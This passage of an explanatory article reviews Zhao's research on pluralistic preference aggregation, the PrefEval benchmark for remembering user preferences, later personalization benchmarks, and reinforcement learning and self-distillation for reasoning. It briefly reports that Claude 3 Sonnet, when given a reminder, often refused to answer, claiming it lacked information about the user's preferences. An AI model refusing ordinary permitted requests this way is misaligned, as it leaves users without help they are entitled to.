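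In an earlier paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the same researchers observed that the rule for combining rewards determines "whose preferences are prioritized and whose are marginalized". Averaging can neglect a group that is hard to please. Counting only the lowest reward ignores everyone else. APPA is a compromise that keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group and gives the group the weight

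$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

where the sum is over all groups. With two groups whose running scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are about 27% and 73%. The worse-served group has more influence on the next update, but the other still counts. Once the rewards are almost equal, APPA returns to a plain average.

The team report that this improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% figure comes from one case, in which Gemma-2-2B ranked the answers to the international survey. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with the most weight on getting the top answers right.

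| Model | Score for the worst-served country |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.434 |
| Fine-tuned on the most common answers | 0.329 |
| Then reinforcement learning, average reward | 0.359 |
| Then reinforcement learning, lowest reward | 0.420 |
| Then reinforcement learning, APPA | 0.461 |

APPA scored 28% higher than averaging, but only 6% higher than the model did before any training, because fine-tuning had made the model much worse. Most of the other gains over averaging were between 2 and 22%. When the two larger models predicted shares instead of rankings, the gains were 2 to 4%.

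APPA therefore has a rule for handling conflict between groups, which GPO lacks, but it cannot steer responses toward a particular group. If 70% of one country favours a policy and 70% of another opposes it, a single response can at best leave both equally dissatisfied. The result also depends on which groups the developer includes, so dividing one country into five regions would give its people more influence.

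Another weakness is the evaluation. Many countries did not answer every survey question, so the researchers filled the gaps with PluralLLM's predictions. They then treated these predictions as the true preferences, both as training targets and as the standard for the final scores. They held back 20% of the data for testing, but scored the responses to it against predictions too.

The results therefore show that the language model learned to match PluralLLM, not that it matches people. Suppose 60% of a country supports a policy and PluralLLM predicts 45%. A model that answers 45% gets the highest score, and one that answers 60% scores lower. PluralLLM's errors could also make the outcome look fairer than it is. If its predictions for small or unusual groups are too close to the average, the groups will seem more alike than they are, and one response will appear to suit them all. The surveys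 contain real percentages for many of the same questions and countries, so the researchers could check this by scoring the trained models against those percentages.

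## What has Zhao found since about user preferences and model reasoning?

GPO receives a person's known answers in a structured form. In a conversation, users usually mention a preference in passing, and the chatbot has to apply it later, when they may not repeat it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (ICLR 2025), Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark called PrefEval to test whether chatbots can do this. Zhao's other main papers since GPO are instead about how language models learn from examples and how to train them to reason.

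### A user who dislikes jazz

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. If the chatbot gives the usual tips, which include jazz clubs, it has ignored that preference.

PrefEval contains 1,000 such pairs of a preference and a query, on 20 everyday topics such as travel, shopping and entertainment. A generic answer to any of the queries would probably go against the paired preference. Each preference comes in three forms. The user states it in one sentence, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options the chatbot offers, or mentions it once in a chat of four to eight turns about something else. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat from real conversations with chatbots between the preference and the query.

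Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the replies. It checked whether each one violated the preference, acknowledged it, made up a different one, and helped the user. The combination of answers gives four types of error:

| Error | In the jazz example |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | Recommends jazz clubs and never mentions the user's dislike |
| Made-up preference | Recommends jazz clubs because the user supposedly loves live music |
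| Inconsistency | Acknowledges the dislike, then recommends a jazz club anyway |
| Unhelpful reply | Avoids jazz but recommends nothing of use |

A reply counted as correct only if it had none of these errors. The team checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that 5% were wrong, a small error rate compared with the differences the benchmark measured.

The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, followed the preference about 80% of the time when the query came soon after it. With five turns in between, accuracy fell below 30%, and with ten turns it was under 10% for most models. Ten turns were about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text, which is far less than these models could take in.

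### Why a reminder helped

Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding a one-sentence reminder before the answer to consider the user's earlier preference worked better than asking the model to criticise and revise its own reply, or showing it examples of step-by-step reasoning about preferences. The table shows the accuracy of three of the strongest models on restaurant queries.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
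|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so Gemini must already have been able to find it in the conversation to get from 7% to 91%. Its main failure at ten turns was therefore a lack of what the paper calls proactiveness, the ability to use a preference without being reminded.

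At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Claude or Gemini, so they probably did fail to find the preference. It still helped o1-preview, though that model also uses extra computation to reason before it answers.

Reminders also had side effects. Models given reminders made up preferences more often, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer because it supposedly lacked information about the user's preferences.

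A multiple-choice version of the test also suggests that the models had not lost the preference. At the same distance of 3,000 tokens and without a reminder, six models chose the only one of four options that respected it 42 to 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Towards Natural Personalization* that models can pass such questions by picking the odd one out, which would weaken this evidence. If three restaurants serve seafood and the fourth doesn't, a model could pick the fourth without any information about the user.

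Unexpectedly, the model followed the original preference more often when the researchers added a conflicting one earlier in the conversation. Adding unrelated preferences also helped, but less. Zhao's team suspect that more talk of preferences draws more of the model's attention to them. In this test, however, the original preference always came after the conflicting one, so a model that just followed the latest statement would have done well.

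Fine-tuning also helped. The team trained Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics, using replies the model itself had written with the reminder, and tested it on the other 20% without the reminder. It did better than the best earlier remedy, which searches the conversation for relevant messages and pastes them into the prompt. Training with at most ten turns of unrelated chat also improved accuracy in conversations of 70 turns. Because the training replies were its own, the model mostly learned to do without a reminder what it could already do with one.

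### From ignoring preferences to overusing them

Every PrefEval query requires the user's preference, so a model could get a perfect score even if it also applied preferences where they made no sense. Newer benchmarks test whether models leave out preferences that don't apply.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a stored memory of a user, with about 150 facts and five preferences. They then asked the models to write formal messages for that user, for example to a tax official. A preference for bold formatting might suit such a message, but a preference for jokes would not. All ten models could recall every preference, but they applied 38 to 86% of those they should have left out, as in a loan application that began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

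| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

The small Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of misuse, 38%, but it also applied only half of the suitable preferences. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made it apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. The instruction to be selective worked much better and reduced suitable use by at most four percentage points. As with PrefEval's reminder, the models could do much more than they did by default.

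*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested the same judgement on newer models and found instructions less effective. Each of its 1,227 items puts the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should be applied in only one. In one item, the user accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and wants advice on what to buy at a market. The user can afford such a coffee in the first situation, but in the second has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose an appropriate reply in both situations when given four options, but when it wrote its own answer to the second, it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

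Across eight models, both written answers suited their situations in only 4 to 18% of pairs. In 71 to 92% of pairs, the model used the preference in both answers. GPT-6 Astra got 18% of the pairs right, and a stricter instruction raised this to 27%.

The scoring is strict. An answer fails if it relies on the preference, even implicitly, where it shouldn't. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one choice for a user alone and another for a user with company, though many people would be happy with an answer like that.

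These results don't show that models have overcome the problem PrefEval measures. Both newer benchmarks supply the preferences as stored memories, much as chatbots with a memory feature do, so the model doesn't have to find them in a long conversation. When Guo and colleagues hid preferences in long conversations and tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performance still fell as the conversations grew longer and the hints less direct.

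Recent PrefEval scores come mostly from small models. In *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with 50 turns of unrelated chat. The model respected 32% of stated preferences and 26% of implied ones when given the full conversation. These figures rose to 89% and 69% with the team's memory system, which trains the model to keep a short profile of the user as it reads the conversation. Nobody appears to have published PrefEval scores for the strongest models of 2026.

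### What a model infers from examples

GPO depends on in-context learning, which Zhao also studied in ordinary language models, asking what rule a model infers from labelled examples in its prompt. Accuracy on new examples only partly reveals that rule, because different rules can produce the same correct labels.

In the NeurIPS paper *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) studied the decision boundary, the line where a model's answer switches from one class to the other. To map it, they put labelled points in the prompt and asked the model to classify many new points spread across the whole area. If a straight line separates the two classes, a simple classifier's boundary will be close to that line. The language models classified test points accurately, but their boundaries were often ragged. Near such a boundary,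 a tiny change to a point can change the model's answer, so a model can score well without having found the simple rule behind the examples.

### Reinforcement learning for diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. To train one, developers hide a random share of the tokens in real text, sometimes nearly all of them, and have the model predict what is missing.

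By early 2025, an open diffusion model called LLaDA performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. But the reinforcement learning methods that had improved reasoning in ordinary models could not be applied directly to diffusion models. In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) set out to adapt them.

They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is unrelated to GPO despite the similar name. For each problem, the model samples a batch of $G$ attempts, and each attempt receives a reward $r$, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In the version that Zhao's team used, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the batch's average:

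$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem, while GRPO uses the batch's average instead.

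The update requires the probability that the model assigns to each attempt. A left-to-right model provides this in one pass, as the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model generates text over many steps, so calculating the probability exactly takes far too much computation. The d1 method estimates it by blanking out the entire answer, predicting all its tokens in a single step and treating them as independent. It also hides random parts of the question at each update, which varies the input slightly and lets the model learn more from the same attempts before it overfits.

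The estimate is crude, but training with it worked. The team first fine-tuned LLaDA on 1,000 worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 21% to 42% on Countdown, a game of combining three numbers to reach a target, and from 12% to 22% on small Sudoku puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose only from 78% to 82%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and reported the best of several checkpoints.

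On hard problems, all eight of GRPO's attempts may be wrong. Every reward and advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the batch. In *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for diffusion models, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text. When all attempts fail, the method places random fragments of a correct solution among the blanks and has the model complete the rest. It leaves out the final answer, because a model given the answer could ignore the reasoning. Completed attempts that reach the right answer replace some of the failed ones, so the batch again contains both successes and failures.

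This reduced the number of all-wrong batches by about 60%. Combined with fine-tuning on shortened solutions, it raised LLaDA's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on GSM8K, and on two harder sets by 8.4 points (MATH500) and 9.9 points (AMC). Unlike GRPO, which only needs a way to check the answer, it needs a written solution to every problem.

### A model as its own teacher

The fine-tuning on PrefEval taught a model to do without a hint what it had done with one. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to mathematics. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model in two roles. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a fixed copy of the original model, receives the problem, a correct solution and the student's attempt. At each token of the attempt, both predict what should come next, and training moves the student's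 prediction towards the teacher's by reducing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\left(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^*$ is the solution, $\hat{y}_{<n}$ is the part of the student's attempt before token $n$, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the attempt. $D$ measures how far the student's prediction $p_S$ is from the teacher's prediction $p_T$. This method gives feedback on every token, even if the attempt fails, whereas GRPO gives one score to the whole attempt.

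On three mathematics competitions, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. All of these are peak scores during training. The new method also generated far fewer tokens, making one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO made eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. In a blog post, Zhao and colleagues note that the method can't help with problems so hard that the model doesn't understand the solution even when given it.

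A later study of a closely related method, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on why Zhao's method helps. It found that a teacher model given the solution writes confidently, with few words such as "wait" or "perhaps". Student models that learned this style lost a useful habit of questioning their own steps, and one model's score on a mathematics competition fell by about 40%. Zhao's method limits how much any single token can contribute to training, partly to keep such words from dominating, and this may offer some protection.

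In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues tested Zhao's method by changing what the teacher receives. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. Zhao's team had trained with this mode on for the teacher and off for the student. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three competitions.

| Training | Test with thinking on | Test with thinking off |
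|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking teacher, correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking teacher, solution to another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Non-thinking teacher, correct solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |

The improvement from 63.1% to about 65% is real but small, and the model also made it when given no solution. With thinking off, the gains are large but depend on the teacher's thinking mode. The student had learned to write out long reasoning even with the mode off. Self-distillation can still be a way to train a model with little compute, but the solutions did not cause the improvement in these experiments.
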